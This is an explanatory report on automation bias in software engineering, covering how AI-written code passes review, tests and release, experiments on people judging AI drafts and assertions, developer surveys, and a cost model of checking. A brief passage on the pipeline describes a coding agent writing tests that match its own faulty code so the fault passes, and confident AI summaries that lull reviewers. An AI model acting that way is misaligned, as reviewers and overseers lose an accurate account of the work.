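# Automation bias in engineering teams: how AI-written code gets accepted and who answers for it in production

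## How AI-written changes reach production, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits and later in fields such as medicine and process control. It became pressing for software teams with the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose finished changes with little step-by-step direction. A developer who works with a coding agent writes less code and spends more of the day deciding whether to accept the agent's code. If the developer accepts it too readily, a fault can reach a system that other people rely on, and someone then has to answer for it.

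### From request to production

In an invented example, the support staff of an online shop can refund only whole orders but want to refund single items. A developer asks a coding agent to add the feature. The request already contains human decisions about who may issue a refund, what happens if the customer paid partly with a voucher, and which existing behaviour must stay the same. The agent has to guess anything the request doesn't specify.

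The agent reads the existing code, edits perhaps a dozen files, writes some tests and returns the result with a summary. This result is an AI draft, which means code, tests or a change description that AI produced and that awaits a person's decision. The developer can accept it, send it back or discard it. Only the developer has seen the draft at this point, and no one is better placed to notice if the agent misread the request.

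Once the developer accepts the draft, it becomes a pull request, a proposed change that stays open for review until someone merges it into the shared codebase. Automated tests then run. Each test is a small program that exercises part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might refund one item of three and check that the refund equals that item's price. The tests run unattended, but people have to decide which tests a change must pass and whether a failure means a fault in the change or in the test. When the draft is AI-written, the agent often wrote the tests as well. If it got the voucher rule wrong, the code and the test will contain the same error, and the test will pass.

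In code review, a person or an AI system other than the author reads a change and decides whether to approve it. The reviewer also decides how closely to read, which the approval record usually doesn't show. Merging is formally a separate decision, though a team can make it automatic after approval. A pull request can also be merged with no recorded review, which is called an unreviewed merge.

Release puts the merged code into production, the live system that users depend on. Someone decides when to release the change, how many users get it first and, ideally, what would justify withdrawing it, all in advance. The team then monitors error rates, complaints and, in this case, the sum refunded per day. Monitoring software can raise an alert, but a person decides whether there is a real fault and whether to reverse the change or repair it in place. A fault that passes every check and reaches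 production is called an escaped defect. The accountable owner, the named person or team responsible for the change, must then explain it, repair it and bear the consequences of its failure.

A control is any review, test, permission or sign-off that a change must pass before or during release. Counting controls can mislead, because a change can pass three of them without anyone checking it. This happens when the developer accepts the draft because a colleague will review it, the colleague approves it because the tests pass, and the tests pass because the agent wrote them to fit its own code.

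### How much code now takes this path

Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic, the company that makes it, in September 2026, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an article on the news site Infobae, summarises the prospectus. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not give the share of generated code that reaches production without human rework.

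Claude's share of Anthropic's code depends on which code is counted. Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic put Claude's share of code entering the production codebase at more than 80%, and its leadership estimated more than 90% only when counting scripts and experimental code. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

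Anthropic is an extreme case, but the volume of code has risen elsewhere too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, handled about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub was handling 275 million a week by mid-2026, and that Claude Code alone was responsible for 4.5% of the public ones. An Anthropic analysis of Claude Code usage found that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Commits are a better measure of how much code there is to read than of how much useful work was done. The Next Web also reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

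### Bias, complacency and calibrated reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The definition covers organisations as well as individuals that favour the system's output despite contradictory information. This bias leads to two kinds of mistakes.

A commission error means doing something wrong because the system recommended it. In the refund case, the agent proposes deleting a check as redundant. A comment above the check explains that it stops staff from refunding the same item twice. The developer accepts the deletion even though the comment is on the screen.

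An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the agent's summary lists no concerns and the security scanner raises no warning, so the developer does not notice that the new refund page never checks whether the user works for the shop.

The deletion could have happened in two morally different ways. The developer may never have read the comment, or may have read it and assumed the agent knew better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. It calls the second strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. The paper associates the weak form with negligence and places it close to complacency.

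Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate calls for, typically because it has worked well so far. Researchers detect it by comparing how many malfunctions people catch when using automation with how many they catch when doing the task by hand. Automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives the system's output when making a decision, relative to everything else they know or could easily find out. The two overlap heavily in practice, since a developer who has stopped checking an agent's work has little to weigh against its recommendation.

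Neither term covers every case of not checking. Calibrated reliance means checking less where the system is reliable and more where it is not. A developer who skims an agent's variable rename but reads its refund logic line by line is being sensible, and will still miss a fault now and then. One escaped defect is therefore weak evidence of bias. Showing bias requires comparing how people handle the same problem with and without the automated system, when better evidence is available to them.

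### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison. Participants performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, judging by the matching design and error rates.

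Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It handled 88 events correctly, missed six, and for the other six, gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

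| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 events the aid did not flag | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 false instructions from the aid | 3.92 followed (65%) | no instructions given |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six false instructions, and 23% followed all six. The figures for missed events measure vigilance more than accuracy, because any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

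The bottom row shows that students with the aid did better over the whole session, by five events in a hundred. This complicates the usual retelling of the 1999 paper. According to the abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That holds for the events the aid failed to flag, and users of the aid did worst where it was wrong. The simulator weighted all events equally, but in production one missing permission check can do more harm than a great many correct changes can offset.

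Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Blind faith in the aid does not explain the errors well, since the students guessed that it gave notice of about 81% of events, when it actually gave notice of 94%. These correlations are suggestive at most, because they come from 39 people who answered the questionnaire after the task, but they fit other findings that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces the bias.

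A second experiment in Skitka's report is directly relevant to code review. In it, 144 students did the task, 48 of them alone and the rest in crews of two who were both responsible for monitoring. Having a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's directives nor adding the word "Verify" to each directive helped. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

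Students working for course credit have little at stake, so the results from professional pilots matter. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such an alert was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

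### Why people stop looking

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate most of a job and leave people the parts they could not automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and operators lose practice at the work they must take over. They therefore need more training than before, even though the machine appears to have made training less necessary. Developers who direct AI and review its code are in a similar position if the ability to spot a bad refund calculation comes partly from having written refund calculations.

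In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention. Complacency appears mostly when people are doing other work at the same time and shift their attention to it from the automated task. It gets worse when the system has performed well for a long time. In their account, people can make commission errors because they don't look at contrary evidence, look without taking it in, or notice it and discount it. In code review, that would mean never opening the file, scrolling past the evidence, or seeing a strange line and assuming the agent had a reason. Both experts and novices are susceptible, and neither practice nor training reliably removes the problem, which is consistent with the mixed training result in Skitka's second experiment.

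None of this research involved systems that write fluent explanations of their own work. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats the bias as a present concern, citing early evidence that relying on AI tools encourages people to trust the tools' output without enough scrutiny. Experiments on programmers test this more directly.

### How software differs from a cockpit

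Accepting a bad draft usually changes nothing that users can see yet, whereas shutting down a healthy engine affects the aircraft in flight. The team can still test the change, release it to a few users first and restore the previous version if something goes wrong. These steps make a lapse of attention at one stage much less dangerous, provided that the later stages check something different. But restoring the old refund code does not bring back money already paid out, or undo a leak of customer data. Checking is also harder for a reviewer, who may need an hour to work out what the correct behaviour is, than for the students in the simulator, who could settle any doubt by glancing at an instrument that was always right.

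Unlike Skitka's students, who did not ask for the aid's instructions, the developer also wrote the request and can check the draft against its purpose. This ought to make checking easier. But the developer also has a reason to want the draft to be right, since accepting it finishes the task, and may miss a mistake in the request itself. A second reader can catch that mistake if they check the code against what the shop needed and not only against the agent's summary.

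## How well developers judge a single AI draft

The developer who asked for a change has to judge the AI's draft before a second reader sees it. To do this properly, they need to work out what the code was supposed to do, trace what it actually does, and look for anything missing. These steps are easier to skip when the code reads well and comes with a confident explanation.

Even a developer who wrote the request can misjudge its intent when reviewing the code, because the agent guesses whatever the request left open, such as the voucher rule in the refund example. A developer who reads the agent's summary first can easily mistake such a guess for an original requirement, and will then check the code against the agent's interpretation of the request.

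Developers can follow what code does by working through it with a particular input, but tidy, well-named code makes this seem unnecessary. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. The AI assistant frequently produced code that checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, which reads like a restatement of the requirement. But the path `/safedir/../passwords` also begins that way, and the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function opens a file it should have refused. One participant asked the assistant for the restriction, got this check and submitted it.

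The same flaw is also an omission, because the code doesn't resolve the path to its final form before checking it. Omissions are hard to spot because there is no suspicious line. The reader has to already have an idea of what should be there, and an explanation that lists the edge cases makes it feel as though someone has worked that out. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who wrote, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me." The developer had merged a change after skimming it, because the model had supplied a neat list of the cases it supposedly handled.

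### An experiment with AI-written assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers judge such assertions correctly. All 86 participants could read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion, and had to say whether the assertion correctly described the function's behaviour.

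An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. The assertions in this experiment checked the result a function returns. An assertion was correct if it never raised an error for a right answer. The researchers took 26 functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion from older OpenAI models. Participants had to assume that the function itself was right.

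One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Participants saw a longer version with two loops, but this one gives the same results:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

Here `set` removes duplicates from a list, and `&` keeps only what both sets contain.

In the assertions, `ret` stands for the returned list. This one is correct:

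```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

This one isn't:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion builds a list of the values in the first list that also occur in the second. Its apparent uniqueness check, `ret.count(value) == 1`, counts how often a value occurs in the function's result, so it doesn't remove duplicates that come from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares that with [1, 1] and reports an error in working code. The two examples in the function's documentation would not reveal the problem, since neither has a duplicate in its first list.

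Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. This was the widest gap for any function in the experiment.

The correct version also has a weakness. A broken function that always returned an empty list would pass it, because an empty list contains nothing that could violate the condition. Kaufman and colleagues treated this as a question of completeness, which participants rated separately. Their completeness ratings rose weakly with the number of bugs an assertion could catch, and they rated correct assertions slightly more complete than incorrect ones. So participants had some sense of which assertions were stronger, even where they missed the logical error.

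Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Developers who recheck only the drafts they feel unsure about could therefore miss errors. Participants who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught it took 123. Experience, skill in Python and use of AI tools did not predict accuracy.

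Most items came with a plain-English comment. The researchers deliberately varied whether it matched the assertion exactly, described a stricter or looser condition, or added some conditions while omitting others. They had registered a prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments didn't. People spent about 20 seconds longer on an item with an exact comment than on one with none.

Participants who read comments that left out a condition judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, and their odds of a correct answer were 42% lower than with an exact comment. Their confidence averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. The loss of accuracy is statistically clear only against exact comments. Accuracy with no comment was 62.7%, a difference that Kaufman and colleagues call anecdotal, and the other kinds of bad comment had no clear effect. Still, comments that leave something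 out are probably the most common kind in AI drafts, since every summary has to omit something.

Ten more programmers then reasoned aloud about five of the functions and got 11 of their 50 judgements wrong. They often compared the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time, which works well when a condition is missing outright but badly when one looks right and computes something else, as `ret.count(value) == 1` does. When participants decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually tried an input that broke it, but mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition.

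Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments, and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it comes from an online survey that used single functions. The researchers expect developers to do worse on larger programs. That seems likely when developers only read the code, but at work they can also run it and usually know the project.

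### Separating ability from leaning

A reader who misses half the faulty drafts may be unable to tell them from good ones, or may be able to tell but require a lot of evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

Signal detection theory assumes that every piece of code arouses some suspicion in the reader. Faulty code arouses more on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some good code looks odd and some faulty code looks fine. The reader flags code when suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty code and for good code, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the reader does no better than guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the reader leans towards accepting.

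Both are calculated from two proportions. H is the share of faulty items that the reader flags, here 0.49. F is the share of good items that the reader flags, here 0.26. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.49) is −0.025 and z(0.26) is −0.643.

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.025 + 0.643 ≈ 0.62

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (−0.668) ≈ 0.33

The programmers therefore leaned towards accepting, but their low sensitivity was the larger problem. A reader with the same d′ and no bias either way would be right about 62% of the time on both correct and faulty items. The participants' average accuracy across the two kinds was about the same, but they made more of their mistakes on the faulty items.

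Suppose a developer judges 1,000 whole drafts exactly this well, and 10% of them are faulty.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Good drafts | 666 | 234 | 900 |
| All drafts | 717 | 283 | 1,000 |

Of the 717 accepted drafts, 51 are faulty. Review has lowered the share of faulty drafts only from 10% to 7.1%, and the developer has sent back nearly five good drafts for every faulty one. Applying the figures to whole drafts is illustrative, because the experiment did not measure d′ for drafts and the 10% is an assumption.

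The example shows why urging people to be more suspicious achieves so little. If the developer stopped leaning toward acceptance but kept the same sensitivity (d′), the share of faulty drafts among those accepted would fall only to 6.3%, and the developer would send back more good drafts, about 340. If d′ rose to 2 and the leaning stayed the same, the share would fall to about 3%, and the developer would send back only about 80 good drafts. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling people to verify the aid's directives also made no detectable difference.

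The positive criterion is not clear evidence of automation bias, because every assertion in the experiment came from an AI model and there was no human-written set for comparison. People may accept assertions by default because most code they see at work is correct, whereas half of these assertions were wrong. Rejecting an assertion also takes more work than accepting it, since it usually means finding an input that breaks it.

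Whether participants tended to accept or reject assertions also varied by function. For `match_parens`, 82% rightly rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one as correct, so most people rejected whichever version they saw. These percentages are based on few judgements, about 14 per assertion on average, but they suggest that people responded to how an assertion looked at least as much as to where it came from.

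### Whether AI authorship makes people less careful

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested the effect of attributing code to AI by changing only a label. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files. Some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without the label. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed.

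The practitioners spent longer looking at code labeled as AI-written. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages and grew with complexity. They spent about 5 seconds more on one six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds more, a 60% increase, on a complex 25-line passage. The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points, since short jumps indicate close reading and long ones indicate skimming. The label made no difference to this distance, so the practitioners scanned code they believed was AI-written no less thoroughly than other code.

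These results suggest that an "AI" label does not make people stop paying attention, but they do not show that anyone caught more faults. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not evaluate whether participants found them, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Extra time is also an ambiguous sign. In the assertion experiment, people who caught errors took longer, but so did people reading exact comments, who were no more accurate. Some of the extra time here may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants said they had used. Seven of those 14 treated the prompt at least partly as a requirement that the code had to meet, and went back and forth between the two. This is a sensible way to work out what the code was meant to do, provided the prompt was right.

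The label did change what 12 of the 32 looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency and assume the logic was correct, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A test manager who expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people do would therefore look least carefully for the kind of error that participants in the assertion experiment missed half the time.

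An earlier comparison at Saarland University points the other way. In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had 19 students add features to a small password manager, twelve in pairs without AI and seven alone with GitHub Copilot. The researchers recorded each episode in which someone needed to know something and how it ended. Episodes with Copilot were more than twice as likely to end with the developer accepting a contribution they didn't fully understand. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, the professor who led the team, attributes this to "a certain degree of complacency".

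The students who used Copilot had no human partner to ask about the code. In a pair, a programmer can ask why a line is there and usually get an answer. The version of Copilot in the experiment mainly offered completions to accept or reject, and participants had no natural way to question it. The comparison therefore changes both the source of the code and the chance to discuss it. The researchers also did not count missed faults, so it is unclear whether accepting code without fully understanding it led to worse programs. Copilot did help as a careful partner might, by suggesting database commands that users had forgotten. Khojah and colleagues' study is the better test of whether authorship matters, but Welter and colleagues' is closer to working with an assistant.

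### Security tasks with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues' experiment has been the usual citation for the claim that AI assistants make programmers careless about security. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used Codex, an OpenAI model several generations old. In the experiment, 33 participants had access to the assistant and 14 worked without it. Most participants were students, and both groups could search the web.

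| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in C, showed no large difference. On all five tasks, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among participants with the assistant, those who gave secure answers trusted it less than those who gave insecure ones. On the file task, average trust was 1.5 out of 5 for those with secure answers and 4.0 for those with insecure ones. Most secure answers also differed substantially from anything the assistant produced. This looks like calibrated reliance by a minority who knew what to distrust, but people who already understood security may equally have had less use for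 the assistant.

The evidence was weaker than its reputation suggests. The group working without the assistant had 14 people, so 21% was three people. When the researchers combined all the tasks and accounted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Later work has not reproduced the effect consistently. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, summarise two other experiments. One, with 58 students, found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs. The other, with 25 participants, found that Copilot improved security on complex problems but made no significant difference on simple ones.

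In a study by Mousavi and colleagues, 44 professional developers each did one task with Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and one without. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. For the Gmail task, Copilot raised the share of working programs from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. It had no significant effect on security, and no program was fully secure with or without it.

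None of the developers, with or without Copilot, checked that the name on the server's security certificate matched the server they meant to reach. An attacker with a certificate for some other site could have exploited this. Most participants expressed confidence in their code, even though the researchers had told them that they would assess its security. Of the 44 who did the Gmail task, seven recognised that their code was insecure, five without Copilot and two with it, a difference too small to mean much. In this study, developers overlooked missing protections in their own code much as they did in the AI's.

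Only two participants deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot. The researchers later continued the saved conversations by asking Copilot to review the code against security best practices. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks, but it did not address several of the gaps in the Gmail programs. Asking for a review takes little effort and is clearly worth doing, but a developer who treats the reply as a complete list will miss the problems it leaves out.

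### What developers say they do

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 professionals who had used AI at work, surveyed in October 2025. In its most quoted result, 96% said they do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, while only 48% said they always check it before committing it. Sonar calls this a "verification gap" in its press release. It sells tools for verifying code, so it has a commercial interest in such a gap.

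The wording of the questions also makes the gap look wider. The 96% includes everyone who chose anything short of "completely agree" when asked whether they trust AI code, even those who mostly trust it. The 48% includes only those who completely agreed that they always check, and leaves out those who agreed somewhat, apparently another 27%. Skipping the check on a spelling correction may also be calibrated reliance. The survey's other answers are more informative. In total, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said that reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less. Stack Overflow, which doesn't have the same commercial stake in verification, got similar results on trust. In its survey, 46% of respondents distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated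 Code* (2025).

Latif and colleagues asked 116 developers in Bangladesh how closely they read AI-generated code before running it. Of these, 25.0% said they read every line thoroughly, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. Almost all (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Most developers could probably say the same about code from colleagues, so that last figure is weak evidence of a problem specific to AI code.

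Respondents who said they read more carefully were much less likely to report accepting code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and reported fewer accepted bugs (−0.53). These habits and outcomes were all self-reported, so general conscientiousness, or a wish to appear conscientious, could account for some of this. About half of developers with at least eight years of experience reported reading thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, experience did not improve accuracy. The two findings are compatible if experience mainly affects whether developers read code carefully and has less effect on how well they judge it when they do.

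Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools, and partway through asked each of them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Three others couldn't find it at all. Two had typed almost none of their code but were just as quick as those who had written it themselves, because their teams had given the agent a file of their conventions, so the code had a structure they already knew. Familiar structure seems to make a draft easier to judge, although the researchers tested whether people could find their way around the code, not whether they caught faults in it.

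Some of the difference between developers may lie in habit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 of an AI tool's suggestions to programmers at a large technology company. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted by developers, and in projects, with higher past acceptance rates. Using this history and details of the setting, a simple model predicted the decision before the suggestion appeared, with 92% accuracy on a balanced sample. These results are consistent with developers having different thresholds for accepting code, but also with some developers getting better suggestions, and the study did not measure whether the suggestions were correct.

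Developers can still discard a suggestion after accepting it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that developers in a study by Sabouri and colleagues eventually kept only 52% of AI suggestions. A developer may accept a draft to try it out and judge it properly only afterwards.

Developers don't always trust the code they accept. One developer Latif and colleagues observed, a recent graduate, doubted some code but accepted it anyway because generating it had already used up paid tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The developer planned to fix any bugs later.

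## When checking a draft is worth the cost

The graduate who accepted doubtful code to avoid wasting paid tokens was weighing a cost against a risk, though perhaps not well. Every developer who skips a check makes a similar trade, and sometimes skipping is the right decision. Distinguishing those decisions from automation bias requires a standard for what a well-informed person would have done.

### The value of a single check

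Expected value gives a rough standard. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious fault, d the chance that a check finds the fault, L the loss if the fault ships, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays the firm when

p × d × L > c

A developer who bears the cost of checking but only a share s of the loss gains from it when

s × p × d × L > c

Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious fault, a check finds half of these faults, each fault that ships costs the firm $20,000, and a check takes an hour of work worth $100. The check then saves the firm 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500 on average, five times what it costs. A developer who bears a tenth of the loss, through disturbed nights or a damaged reputation, gains only $50 from a check that takes $100 of their time. It is in their interest to skip it, even if they estimate every quantity correctly. They would break even if they bore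 a fifth of the loss.

If a better model cuts p to 0.005, the check is worth $50 to the firm as well, and skipping it is right for everyone. Checking 1,000 such drafts would cost $100,000 and prevent $50,000 of losses. Without checks, the firm would lose about $100,000 to five faults. Investigators would find an unread draft behind each one, but that would not show that the policy was wrong.

The answer changes again when L exceeds $40,000. For a permissions change that could expose customer records at a cost of $2 million, the check is worth $5,000 even at the lower fault rate. A developer who bore 10% of the loss would want to make that check too, but no employee will bear $200,000. The worst that usually happens to the developer is losing the job, so s tends to shrink as L grows, and the developer has much less interest in checking than the firm does on the most dangerous changes, where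 the gap is largest.

The formula leaves out false alarms. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers flagged 26% of the correct assertions. If developers flagged good drafts at the same rate and wasted $200 on each false alarm, the average check would cost about $49 more. The formula also counts every fault the developer misses as one that ships. If a reviewer would later have caught half of the faults the developer's check finds, the check is worth $250 to the firm instead of $500. That reduction applies only if the reviewer has time to read the change.

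Developers also choose how long to read. Suppose each further hour of checking finds half of the faults still in the draft, so that d = 1 − 2^(−t) after t hours. In the original example, the firm would want the developer to read for about 2.8 hours. A developer bearing a fifth of the loss would stop after half an hour, and one bearing a tenth wouldn't start, because even the first few minutes wouldn't be worth their time. A modest fall in s can therefore end checking.

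### Bias, incentives and lack of time

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who can do a task personally, delegate it to AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. In their basic model, better AI can leave the employer worse off even though the worker has no false beliefs.

Suppose a worker succeeds 75% of the time and cannot spot the AI's errors. In the paper's illustrative units, success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, and doing the task takes effort worth 1 unit to the worker. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating saves that unit but loses 10% of 14, or 1.4, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7, so the worker delegates and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The employer loses 1.3 through the extra failures and gains back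 0.3, the value it places on the worker's saved effort in this example. Delegation hurts the employer while the AI is nearly as good as the worker, but helps both sides once the AI is better.

Too little checking can thus come from a small s, which is an incentive problem, or from a wrong belief about p or d, as in automation bias. Lack of time is a separate cause. If eight drafts arrive in a day, each worth $500 to check, and the developer has three free hours, five drafts will go unread however well informed and conscientious the developer is. The best the developer can do is pick the three where checking prevents the most loss. The firm has either bought too little checking time or generated too many drafts.

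| Cause | What is wrong | What would increase checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The developer thinks faults are rarer than they are, or that a skim finds more than it does | Accurate figures for p and d, with the same stake and the same time |
| Incentives | The developer bears too little of the loss | A larger stake, with no new information or time |
| Capacity | The checks worth making take more hours than the developer has | More free time, with the same information and stake |

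A team could ask developers to estimate the fault rate, then compare their answers with what a thorough inspection of some drafts finds. It could also compare how the same developer checks drafts on busy and quiet days, or before and after becoming responsible for repairing their own changes at night. If developers spend a free afternoon generating more drafts, as pay tied to volume would encourage them to do, lack of time was probably not what kept them from reading the earlier ones.

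Real cases will often mix these causes. Skitka's students made more errors if they felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility, which looks like a small s, but a second task also competed for their attention. Huang and colleagues extended their model and found that overestimating the AI worsened over-delegation, and that a tight time budget could rule out careful checking even for a worker who wanted to do it. Rewarding visible checking led more workers to check, though the size of the effect depended on their ability.

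People who overestimate d, thinking a skim finds most faults, will stop too early, and people who think the fault is impossible to find won't look. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who program, each describing one task and how the researcher had checked the AI's output. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable association with the checks they reported, but it was linked to how much they trusted the tool and how capable they felt of doing the work themselves. These are recollections, mostly from people at American universities, but Kaufman and colleagues also found that programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

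The true d may be low. Huang and colleagues showed how their model could be fitted to data by using the records of one clinician who had diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. They inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending two thirds as long on each case as when working alone. One clinician's results are weak evidence about developers, but with a d of 0.09 the $500 check in the example would be worth only about $90, less than it costs. A firm in that position would need to improve its checks before adding more.

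### Why the fault rate is hard to learn

A developer can quickly learn whether a draft runs, but it takes much longer to learn how often drafts contain serious faults, because most drafts have none and other people tend to find the faults late. For example, an accountant might discover a voucher error when reconciling the month's refunds. If the engineer on duty then fixes it without telling the developer who accepted the draft, that developer will remember the draft as one that worked.

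Suppose a developer has accepted 50 drafts unread and heard of no serious fault. If p, the chance that a draft has a serious fault, were 0.05, the chance of 50 drafts without one would be about 8%. If p were 0.005, it would be 78%. A developer who heard about every serious fault and initially thought the two rates equally likely could put the chance of the higher rate at 9%. A check would then be worth about $90 on average, so skipping it would be reasonable.

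But if the developer hears about only one fault in five, a clean record is 61% likely at the higher fault rate and 95% likely at the lower one. The chance of the higher rate is still 39%, and a check is worth about $225. After 50 drafts and no complaints, the developer should therefore keep checking, though the same record would justify stopping if every fault were reported. Developers can easily make the mistake of assuming that every fault would have been reported, even without any special deference to machines.

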